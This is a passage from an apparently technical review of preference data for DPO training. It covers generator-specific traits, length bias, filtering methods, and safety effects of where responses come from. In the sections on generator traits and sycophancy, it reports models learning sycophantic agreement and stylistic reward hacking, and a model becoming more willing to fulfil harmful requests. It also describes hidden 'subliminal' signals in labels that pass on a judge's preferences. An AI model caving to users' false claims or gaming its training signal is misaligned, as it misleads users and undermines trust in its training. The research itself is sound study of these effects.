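For general chat quality, a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses usually worked better, as when Xiao and colleagues used rejected responses that scored near $\mu-2\sigma$. Helpfulness and clarity depend on the whole answer, so a rejected response often can't be made by adding a single error, and a small difference in score may be noise.

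These results conflict less than they seem to, because two responses can be close in wording without being close in quality, and vice versa. In the sandwich example, the hard rejected response has nearly the same text as the chosen one, but its answer is completely wrong. Two polished essays, on the other hand, can be equally good with hardly a sentence in common. The evidence for hard negatives mostly concerns pairs like the sandwich example, while the evidence for wide gaps mostly concerns pairs like the two essays.

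## Unintended traits learned from the generating models

A hard negative removes irrelevant differences from a single pair, but other differences recur across a whole dataset, often because one model wrote most of the chosen responses and another wrote most of the rejected ones. If the first model uses more bullet points, DPO teaches the trained model to use more of them too, along with whatever makes the first model's answers better.

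The formula for the policy that minimizes the loss gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a trait appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, and that the policy can change only how often it shows the trait. The best policy then multiplies its odds of showing the trait by

$$\left(\frac{p_c/(1-p_c)}{p_r/(1-p_r)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the trait appears in 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, the fraction is 21. At $\beta=1$, a policy that initially showed the trait half the time would then show it 95% of the time, more often than the chosen responses do. At $\beta=0.1$, it would show the trait almost always. If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and the policy shows the trait as often as it did before training, however common the trait is in the data.

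### How well a trait predicts the label

Curci and colleagues measure the problem by asking how often someone could pick out the chosen response by looking only at the trait. If one response has the trait and the other doesn't, the guesser picks the one that has it, and otherwise tosses a coin. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, only the chosen response has the trait in 63% of pairs, and the two responses match in 34%. The guesser is right in all of the first group and half of the second, or 80% in total. In general,

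$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Curci and colleagues prove this for two fixed models that write their responses independently. But the arithmetic holds for any set of pairs, including pairs labelled by a judge, as long as $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the trait's rates among the chosen and rejected responses.

Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the two models still differ in the same ways. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the two models show a trait at rates of 0.9 and 0.3 on maths prompts, but 0.3 and 0.9 on an equal number of coding prompts. The overall rates are then both 0.6 and the trait looks harmless, but a policy that can tell maths from code can still reach 80% accuracy on each.

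Using a judge to label the pairs can weaken the link between a model's traits and the preferred response, even with only two generators. Suppose model A uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and model B in 30%, and a judge that ignores formatting prefers A's response on 60% of prompts. Bullet points then appear in 66% of chosen responses and 54% of rejected ones. Guessing that the response with bullet points was chosen, and guessing at random when both or neither have them, is right only 56% of the time. With many generators, differences between models can also cancel out, unless the trait tends to accompany quality. For example, if stronger models generally write longer answers, chosen responses will still tend to be longer in a larger pool.

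### Two generators compared with many

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, an open model with one billion parameters. The dataset contained responses from many models, labelled by a judge. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with one from a larger model and one from a smaller model, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. They did this with five pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

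The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The five replacements changed it by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, an average loss of 0.14. Other models also gained less from single pairs of generators. The table shows the changes in their average over seven benchmarks.

| Model trained | Original data | Single pairs, average | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
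| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The original data has more generators than the single pairs, and it also has a judge. To try to separate these two effects, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score, drew the two responses in each pair from different tiers, and always labelled the higher-tier response as preferred. This recovered part of the lost gain for three of the four models (last column), mostly through better scores on IFEval. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 9.1 points on IFEval but lost 3.1 on grade-school maths.

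This test doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because changing the generators also changed the quality of the responses. Anyone who knew which models wrote the two responses could still identify the chosen one every time, but this link between source and label was harder to exploit because no single trait distinguished all the chosen responses.

Curci and colleagues looked for such habits in answers to GSM8K questions. They recorded 11 formatting features, such as boxed answers, bold text and numbered lists, but excluded length. They then trained a simple classifier on these features to tell chosen from rejected responses. For one OLMo 2 pair, the classifier scored a random chosen response higher than a random rejected one 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a second pair, picked as an extreme case, it did so 100% of the time.

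The training curves also fit the explanation that the policy learned a stylistic shortcut. During DPO, the policy's implicit rewards ranked the single-pair data correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking. But judges' decisions are noisy, and noisy labels are harder to fit, so part of the difference would probably appear even without a stylistic shortcut. Curci and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by removing the formatting differences and retraining.

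### Why the results conflict with earlier ones

Geng and colleagues found that preference data from a single pair of Qwen 2.5 models worked as well as the much more expensive Tülu 3 data. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain why this result disagrees with that of Curci and colleagues, who tested OLMo2-1B-SFT on IFEval, TruthfulQA, MATH and GSM8K. On the same four kinds of test, Geng's model averaged 65.6 with the single-pair data and 65.8 with the Tülu 3 data.

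The models being trained are a more likely reason. Geng and colleagues compared the two kinds of data on SFT models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Curci and colleagues trained one much smaller SFT model and several chat models that their developers had already finished training. A small model may learn a formatting habit more easily than it learns why one answer is better, though neither group tested this.

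Training settings may also matter. On single-pair data, Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often damaged the model, so they also tried rates as low as $10^{-8}$. They take this sensitivity as further evidence of a shortcut. Very low rates also leave a model close to where it started, which could explain why so many of the changes are near zero.

Single-pair data can improve a model's average score while damaging particular skills. In *Olmo 3* (2025), it raised a 7B model's average from 51.9 to 57.6, compared with 55.5 for an older multi-model dataset, but lowered its IFEval score from 83.2 to 78.6.

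### Length

Length is the easiest of these traits to measure. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. For the two Gemma models, the figures were 87% and 723 characters. A policy could get most of those labels right by ranking the longer response higher.

Length can't explain all of Curci and colleagues' results. The chosen response was longer in slightly less than half of the OLMo 2 pairs, yet OLMo2-1B-SFT performed worse after training on those pairs than after training on the Qwen pairs. They also divided each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, which reduces the effect of length on the loss.

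Standard DPO has no such correction. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plots the loss on 1,000 random pairs and finds that it is larger when the chosen response is longer, so those pairs have more influence on training. The sum over tokens can produce this pattern. If training has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 400-token response has a log-ratio of −4 and a 200-token response has a log-ratio of −2. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair of these responses has a weight of 0.55 if the longer one is chosen and 0.45 if it is rejected. The paper's remedy gives later tokens less weight.

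A developer can also correct the data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a DPO-trained model labels new pairs with its own implicit rewards. The chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a length penalty in the reward, they were 21 characters shorter. Without the penalty, each round of training would have favored longer responses, and the next round would have built on them.

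In a fifth of the Olmo 3 developers' judge-labelled pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of their pairs labelled by model size, it was at least 564 tokens longer. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers kept only pairs with a difference of at most 100 tokens. They did not apply this limit to the other prompts, and they note that longer answers help with reasoning.

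The limit made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its mathematics scores after DPO, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers when they read them. After the next stage, reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model was better. The developers suspect this was because the 7B model had only 8,000 tokens per response in that stage, and a concise model could do more with them.

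Length can still predict which response was chosen even when the length difference within each pair is capped. If every chosen response were longer than its rejected partner by less than the cap, all the pairs would pass the filter and length would predict every label. To remove this signal, the longer response has to be rejected about as often as it is chosen.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

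Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that models can learn sycophantic agreement, a trait that, unlike formatting and length, is not visible in the responses. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" They measured sycophantic agreement by counting how often a model switched to a wrong answer.

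Olmo 3 7B did this 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yet its preference data contains hardly any conversations of this kind. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. In those 11, both responses comply with the user and differ only in quality.

The chosen responses weren't more likely to agree with users in general either. A judge model found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with an opinion or belief in the prompt. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, so taken at face value, the pairs train a model to correct people.

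Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the half of the data in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. When challenged, the larger model abandoned its answer 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. They then trained the same SFT model on responses from other pairs of generators. The table gives the share of answers that each resulting model abandoned, compared with 12.5% for the SFT model before this training.

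| Chosen over rejected | Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-14B over 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B over 14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

In the first row, the trained model gives in almost three times as often as the model that wrote its chosen responses, so it can't simply be imitating that model. It has learned how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones and exaggerated that difference, as in the experiment with section headings. Blank and colleagues therefore compared the trained model's rate with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the chosen and rejected generators. This log-ratio, which follows from the same formula for the best policy,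 accounted for 76% of the variation between the trained models.

The OLMo 2 rows support their explanation because the smaller model is more sycophantic, and choosing its responses raised the trained model's sycophancy rate. The last two rows do not fit. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, but choosing its responses nearly doubled the rate, and choosing the 4B model's responses halved it. Another trait that comes with model size seems to affect the rate, perhaps a greater readiness to reconsider an answer.

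The 0.6% in the second row also needs qualifying, because reversing the labels did little to make the model keep its answer when the user suggested another. Blank and colleagues showed this in a further test in which the user named a specific wrong answer. The SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time, the official DPO model 96.7%, and the model trained on reversed labels 81.7%. Reversing the labels also lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model often failed to state its choice within the length limit.

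SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other losses that use both good and bad responses, including KTO and SimPO, gave rates of 32% to 45%, so the effect isn't specific to DPO's formula.

How the pairs were built mattered more. Training on Tülu 3's official data, which a judge labelled from a large pool of models, lowered sycophantic agreement from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept those prompts but generated the responses with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend choosing generators with similar levels of sycophancy, or letting a judge select from a large pool. The second option is only a partial safeguard, because Olmo 3's own judge-labelled pairs still raised the rate to 21.1%, possibly because the judge preferred responses from the stronger models in the pool more often and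 those models were also more sycophantic.

### Looking for the pairs responsible

Blank and colleagues tried to find and remove preference pairs that might be causing sycophancy. They measured how DPO changed the model's internal activations, then looked for pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction as that change. Removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy.

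The same method has worked on other traits. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used it to study OLMo 2 7B, which became much more willing to fulfil harmful requests after DPO if the prompt also contained a distractor. According to Blank and colleagues, removing 30,000 pairs reduced that behavior by 63%. Ai2, which develops Olmo, describes a related case in which researchers traced greater compliance with harmful requests to individual pairs and then tested targeted changes. The search also found a trait that few people would think to test for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond.

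Sycophancy may be harder to remove because nearly every pair carries a little of it. Blank and colleagues tested this with logit-linear selection, a method from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. The developer writes a system prompt $s$ that describes a trait, and a model scores each pair by how much that prompt shifts its preference toward the chosen response:

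$$w=\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x,s)}{p(y_l\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_l\mid x)}$$

The highest-scoring pairs can teach the trait even if they look ordinary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that DPO on these pairs strengthens the trait more than DPO on a random subset, including when a different model scored the pairs.

Blank and colleagues reproduced this on an older preference dataset. But on the Qwen3 pairs from Olmo 3, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy less than 3 points more than training on a random 25,000, and with Olmo 3's own training settings there was no difference. Random subsets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 pairs gave sycophancy rates of 14%, 27% and 33%. If the signal is spread that evenly, deleting 60,000 of 260,000 pairs should leave most of the effect.

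Supervised training has a similar problem. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove habits that Olmo 3 picked up during SFT, such as saying "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", but removing the 10% of documents that various methods identified as responsible did not reduce how often the model said it.

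A labeller can also add hidden signals. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a neutral model wrote sequences of numbers, and a judge model with a preference for cats, lions or pandas labelled them. The labels alone could pass the judge's preference to the neutral model. Both models were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, and earlier work had found that using copies of the same model strengthens such effects.

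### Responses from other models and safety

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied how the source of the responses affects safety. They first ran SFT on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using data that included safety examples. They then trained each model on 10,000 pairs built in one of several ways from the same safety-related prompts. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o gave the model's response the worst harmfulness rating.

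| Chosen over rejected | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen response over the model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Larger open model's response over the model's own | 50 | 62 | 68 |
| Best over worst from six similar-sized models | 26 | 17 | 40 |
| Best over worst from all 11 models | 30 | 5 | 39 |
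| Original pairs, labelled by people | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| Best over worst of the model's own responses | 16 | 3 | 29 |

The first three methods always used the model's own response as the rejected one and produced by far the least safe models. In the methods labelled "best over worst", a reward model picked both the preferred and the rejected response. Pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the safest result for all six models. The methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks such as MMLU.

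When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. When the model being trained wrote both responses, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs with almost no detectable difference contain too little information about safety.

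The experiments did not identify the shortcut. The starting model gave harmful answers to 51% of requests. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With only 100 requests, none of these differences from 51% is clearly distinguishable from chance.

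The first three methods also don't check that the chosen response is safer than the rejected one. After safety training, the model's own response will often be a refusal, and marking it as rejected teaches the model to refuse less. Razin and colleagues observed something similar when they paired refusals with refusals. Learning to refuse less could make the models unsafe even if GPT-4o's style had no effect.

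### Is there a common cause?

In the worst datasets of both Wang and colleagues and Curci and colleagues, a response's label could be predicted from which model wrote it. Both policies fitted the pairs unusually well without improving at the task, and drawing responses from more models helped. When one model writes both responses, its identity doesn't reveal which one is preferred, and those pairs produced the safest models. It is therefore plausible that the poor results in both studies have the same cause.

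The link between source and label is unlikely to be the whole cause. In the best test so far, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen pairs. The source then no longer predicted every label, but the trained model's average did not improve. If a perfect link were harmful in itself, weakening it should have helped. In the safety experiments, the model's own pairs also beat pools ranked by the same reward model, but this could reflect the benefits of on-policy data as much as the absence of a shortcut.

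Like the formatting problem, Olmo 3's sycophancy involves a link between which model wrote a response and whether it was labeled chosen or rejected, but the harm is different. Formatting can distract a policy from the intended preference, so it learns too little. Olmo 3 learned the intended preference and improved on most benchmarks, but it also learned sycophancy from the larger generator. More varied formatting would not prevent this if all the chosen responses still came from a more sycophantic model.

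A developer could balance the data so that the source model predicts which response was preferred no better than chance. GPT-4o preferred the smaller Qwen model's response on 19.5% of the Tülu 3 prompts. Keeping all of those pairs and an equal number in which the larger model's response was preferred would leave about 106,000 of the 271,000 pairs, each still with a better and a worse response.

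## Filtering pairs and predicting the value of a dataset

Balancing the Qwen pairs by source would discard about 60% of them. Other filters score each pair and discard up to 90% of a dataset, and their developers often report that training on the remaining pairs gives a better model than training on the full dataset. But some of these filters keep the pairs that a model ranks most easily, while others keep the ones it gets wrong.

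### Dropping poor chosen responses

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, compare each chosen response with what the policy can already write. At the start of every epoch (one pass through the data), the policy writes a new response to each prompt. If a reward model scores the new response higher than the chosen one, they permanently remove the pair. They reason that a poor chosen response does more harm than a good rejected one, because making a poor response more likely takes probability away from better ones, while making one good response less likely still leaves many others.

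The filter was tested on Anthropic's HH data with a 2.8B Pythia model. A quarter of the data had the original responses, and the rest had responses from the SFT model. On the helpfulness half, GPT-4o preferred the filtered model's answers to the SFT model's 62.8% of the time, compared with 54.3% for ordinary DPO. On the harmlessness half, the figures were 94.4% and 89.1%.

In another test, half of the pairs had the better of two samples as the chosen response, and half had the best of 16. A 1.4B model trained on this mixture with the filter did about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on best-of-16 pairs alone. Order statistics show how the filter can work even though it relies on one random sample per check. Suppose that the reward model ranks perfectly and the policy stays the same. A new sample beats the better of two with probability 1/3 and the best of 16 with probability 1/17.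 After $k$ checks, a best-of-$n$ response survives with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

After five checks, 29% of the best-of-two pairs and 76% of the best-of-16 pairs remain, so the better pairs have grown from half of the dataset to 73%. The filter has also discarded nearly half of all pairs, including a quarter of the better ones. The filter will discard more as the real policy improves.

This filter ignores the rejected response, so it keeps ties between two excellent answers. It would also throw away most pairs from two weak models, even though such pairs can improve a stronger model if the quality gap is large enough.

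### Large implicit margins or small ones

Most other filters use a margin. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, combine the reward margin with an implicit margin. They train a 3B Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset, then use it to compute an implicit margin for every pair. A Skywork reward model supplies the reward margin. They clip each margin $m$ to a range from $L$ to $U$ and convert it to a rough probability that the label is right, $p=(m-L)/(U-L)$. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ from the two margins, the combined probability is

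$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.8 combine to 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.2 combine to 0.5. The formula assumes that the two sources make independent errors. The two margins are only weakly correlated in UltraFeedback, which makes this assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Deng and colleagues argue that wrong labels make a model learn weaker preferences between responses. In the earlier calculation, this effect stopped DPO from separating the responses beyond an implicit margin of 1.39 when 20% of labels were reversed. Large-margin pairs have fewer reversed labels, so training on them counteracts the effect.

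To test the idea, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways from three datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH and UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4. They tested the models trained on UltraFeedback with the older AlpacaEval.

| Pairs used | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest reward margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
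| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins nearest zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Largest combined margins | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Each margin used alone failed on one dataset. The reward margin did slightly worse than random selection on HH, and the implicit margin did much worse on TL;DR. Combining the two margins worked well on all three datasets.

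They then kept 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the dataset, and trained 8B models. The second dataset in the next table, Llama-UltraFeedback, has the same prompts but responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and dataset | Random tenth | Reward margin | Implicit margin | Combined | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (SFT), UltraFeedback | 12.3 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
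| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.7 | 26.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3-8B (SFT), Llama-UltraFeedback | 11.6 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 31.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |

The selected tenth also beat the full dataset on three other models, by 8.0 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 6.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. The abstract reports improvements of 3% to 8%, but the length-controlled gains across all seven comparisons range from 0.2 to 8.0 points, with three between 1.4 and 2.2. On the original UltraFeedback responses, the combination was hardly better than the implicit margin alone.

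Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also keep pairs with large implicit margins, though they describe the filter as removing examples that are too difficult for the model. They split the dataset in half, train a copy of the SFT model with DPO on each half, and use each copy to compute the DPO loss on the other half. They do this for three different splits and average each pair's losses. Since the DPO loss falls as the implicit margin rises, the pairs with the lowest losses are those with the largest margins. For UltraFeedback, they keep the half with the lowest losses and train on it from easy to hard.

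This method, Selective DPO, raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1 to 27.1 for a Mistral-7B SFT model and from 18.2 to 24.9 for a Llama-3-8B one. The DPO baselines came from an earlier paper, so some of the gain may come from differences in training. Raw win rates rose more, to 28.9 and 25.3, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to favor longer responses.

They argue that the difficult pairs are mostly not errors. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, performance did not recover. But this only rules out that most of those labels were wrong, because if half were wrong, reversing them all would still leave half wrong. Better evidence for their view is that the best share of the data to keep grew with model size, from 64% for a 3B Qwen model to 81% for a 14B one. Label errors alone would not obviously produce that pattern, although a larger model may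 also be less affected by them.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins, arguing that a model learns most from pairs it can't yet rank. They compute the margins with an existing Llama-3 model already trained with DPO, then train a different model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The table again gives length-controlled win rates.

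| Dataset | Pairs | All pairs | Random 10% | Lowest implicit margins, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 385,000 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

The low-margin pairs beat a random selection by about a point on every dataset. Selecting the pairs and training on them took 83 minutes for the Skywork data, compared with 126 minutes for training on all of it.

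The theory behind the filter is weaker than these results. Qi and colleagues point out that, if negative margins are excluded, a pair's weight in the gradient is largest when its margin is near zero. But that weight applies to the model that computed the margins. The model they then train starts with a weight of 0.5 on every pair, so the selected pairs have no advantage at first. The filter also ranks pairs by signed value, so it doesn't exclude negative margins. If the selecting model ranks the rejected response higher in more than a tenth of the pairs, every pair the filter keeps will have a negative margin. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, pairs with negative margins were by far the worst to train on.

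### Keeping the hard pairs but training on them differently

A developer can also change the loss instead of dropping pairs. *DA-DPO* (2026), a method for models that take images as well as text, keeps every pair and scales $\beta$ according to the pair's difficulty. This reduces overfitting on easy pairs.

An older method, *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024), removes pairs with small reward margins before DPO. The paper's explanation is that when two responses have nearly the same text, raising the probability of one makes it harder to lower the probability of the other. However, a small reward margin indicates that the responses are similar in quality, not necessarily in wording.

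In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train on the pairs that filtering would remove. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the pairs with a clear difference in judge score, from the largest difference to the smallest. It then runs SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs. If both responses in a pair are good, the policy can learn from one without being trained to make the other less likely. On UltraFeedback, they used the 7,387 pairs with score differences below 0.5 for SFT.

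For a Llama-3-8B SFT model, the length-controlled win rate was 14.4 with MixDPO and 9.4 with DPO. Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across three benchmarks, but the same model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, fell from 20.4 to 16.6. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.5, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the win rate to 3.8, about the same as before any preference training. SFT therefore worked well on a small group of near-ties but poorly on pairs with a modest but real difference.

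The order of training may explain part of the gain. A final round of SFT can shorten a model's answers whichever pairs it uses, and this may raise the length-controlled score. Running the last phase on 7,387 chosen responses picked at random would show how much of the gain depends on the pairs being close.

### Estimating what a pair can still teach

Huang and colleagues, who published the sentence-game and Zulu pairs, subtract one kind of margin from the other. Their measure, alignment potential, is

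$$M_{AP}=|m_{\text{reward}}|-|m_{\text{implicit}}|$$

where $m_{\text{reward}}$ is the pair's reward margin and $m_{\text{implicit}}$ its implicit margin. In theory, a perfectly trained policy has an implicit margin equal to the true reward margin. A pair with a large reward margin and a small implicit one therefore has the most left to teach.

The absolute values help keep wrongly labelled pairs from being selected. Without them, the Zulu pair would score $6.2-(-5.5)=11.7$, about seven times the dataset's average, and would be among the first selected. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3. But the score is the same whether the policy or the reward model is confidently wrong. If the Zulu pair's label had been right, the pair would have shown the kind of policy error that training should correct, and it would still have scored 0.7.

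Huang and colleagues kept the top 40% of pairs and trained mainly with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model. Training on these pairs gave a higher length-controlled win rate than training on a random 40%, by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9b-it. Selecting pairs with the measure also worked better than selecting them by either margin alone.

When they used it to add 10,000 newly generated pairs to a dataset, the benefit depended on the loss. With SimPO, the Llama model scored 43.8 with the selected pairs and 35.8 with 10,000 extra UltraFeedback pairs. With DPO, it scored 42.8 and 42.7. The two additions also had different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, but it gives reason to doubt that the SimPO gains carry over fully to DPO.

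Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, estimate how much a training step on a pair would improve the policy's average response. The direction of a DPO step is proportional to $\sigma(-z)(g_w-g_l)$, where $z$ is the implicit reward margin and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. They estimate the direction that improves average quality from the same two responses, as $q_wg_w+q_lg_l$, where $q$ is a response's quality. If the two gradients are at right angles and equally long, multiplying the two directions gives

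$$\text{benefit}\propto\sigma(-z)\,(q_w-q_l)$$

A pair is therefore valuable if its responses differ greatly in quality and the model doesn't yet rank them correctly. The paper describes the factor $\sigma(-z)$ as favoring confident preferences, but the formula gives them less weight. The assumption that the two responses' gradients are at right angles is doubtful when the responses share much of their wording, since their gradients will overlap.

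GAP-DPO samples ten responses per prompt and keeps the pair with the highest estimated benefit. In the experiments, LLaMA2-7B was trained to write like a particular user. Quality was measured by ROUGE, which counts word overlap with the user's actual text. Choosing pairs by the quality difference alone gave ROUGE-1 scores of 0.448 for paper abstracts and 0.251 for news headlines. Including $\sigma(-z)$ gave 0.448 and 0.264. Earlier methods reached at most 0.417 and 0.227, so most of the improvement came from simply pairing the best response with the worst. Because ROUGE was used both to select the pairs and to grade the results, the scores may overstate the improvement a reader would notice.

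### Four pairs in six orders

The following invented pairs show how much the rules differ, assuming that all scores are on one scale and that every method has the same implicit margins.

| Pair | Score of chosen response | Score of policy's new response | Reward margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and already learned | 9 | 7 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| B: clear but not yet learned | 8 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
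| C: a tie | 9 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| D: a wrong label | 6 | 7 | 3.5 | −3.0 |

For the combined margin, let both clipping ranges run from −5 to 5.

| Rule | Order, best first | Values in that order |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin alone | A, D, B, C | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 0.1 |
| Combined margin | A, B, D, C | 0.97, 0.81, 0.59, 0.51 |
| Lowest loss (Selective DPO) | A, B, C, D | 0.05, 0.60, 0.69, 3.05 |
| Lowest implicit margin | D, C, B, A | −3.0, 0.0, 0.2, 3.0 |
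| Alignment potential | B, A, D, C | 2.8, 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Estimated benefit (GAP-DPO) | D, B, A, C | 3.33, 1.35, 0.19, 0.05 |

Filtered DPO would drop only D, because the policy's new response beats the chosen one. MixDPO would use C for SFT and the other three for DPO. A developer who could keep only two pairs would pick A and B under three of the six rules, and would include the pair with the wrong label under the other three.

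### Why the advice conflicts

The reward margin reflects the difference in quality between the two responses, while the implicit margin reflects what a particular model has learned. In pairs B and D, the scorer gives the two responses clearly different scores, but the model does not reproduce that difference. This makes B a useful example and D a dangerous one. A small or negative implicit margin can mean a hard case, a tie or a wrong label, and we can't tell which from the margin alone.

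The right filter therefore depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose a developer keeps the tenth of the data with the lowest implicit margins, and that all the wrong labels fall into that tenth. If 2% of the original labels are wrong, 20% of the kept ones are, which leaves 60% of the initial training signal. If 5% are wrong, half of the kept labels are wrong and no signal remains. At 8%, the selected data would train the model in the wrong direction. No real selector puts every wrong label in the kept tenth, but published error rates for people and AI judges are well above 8%.

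The results of Deng and colleagues may differ from those of Qi and colleagues because their selectors gathered different kinds of pair. Deng and colleagues computed margins with a model trained on a sample of the same dataset, so a strongly negative margin means that the pair contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data, which is often a sign of an error. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other data, so a negative margin may only mean that the dataset contains something the model had not learned. This explanation is untested, and the two groups also trained different models on different numbers of pairs.

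Researchers use even the term "implicit margin" for different quantities. Gao and colleagues average several copies of the model they are about to train, while Huang and colleagues use the untrained policy's log-probability per token. A pair can look easy by one definition and hard by the other.

### Measuring a whole dataset

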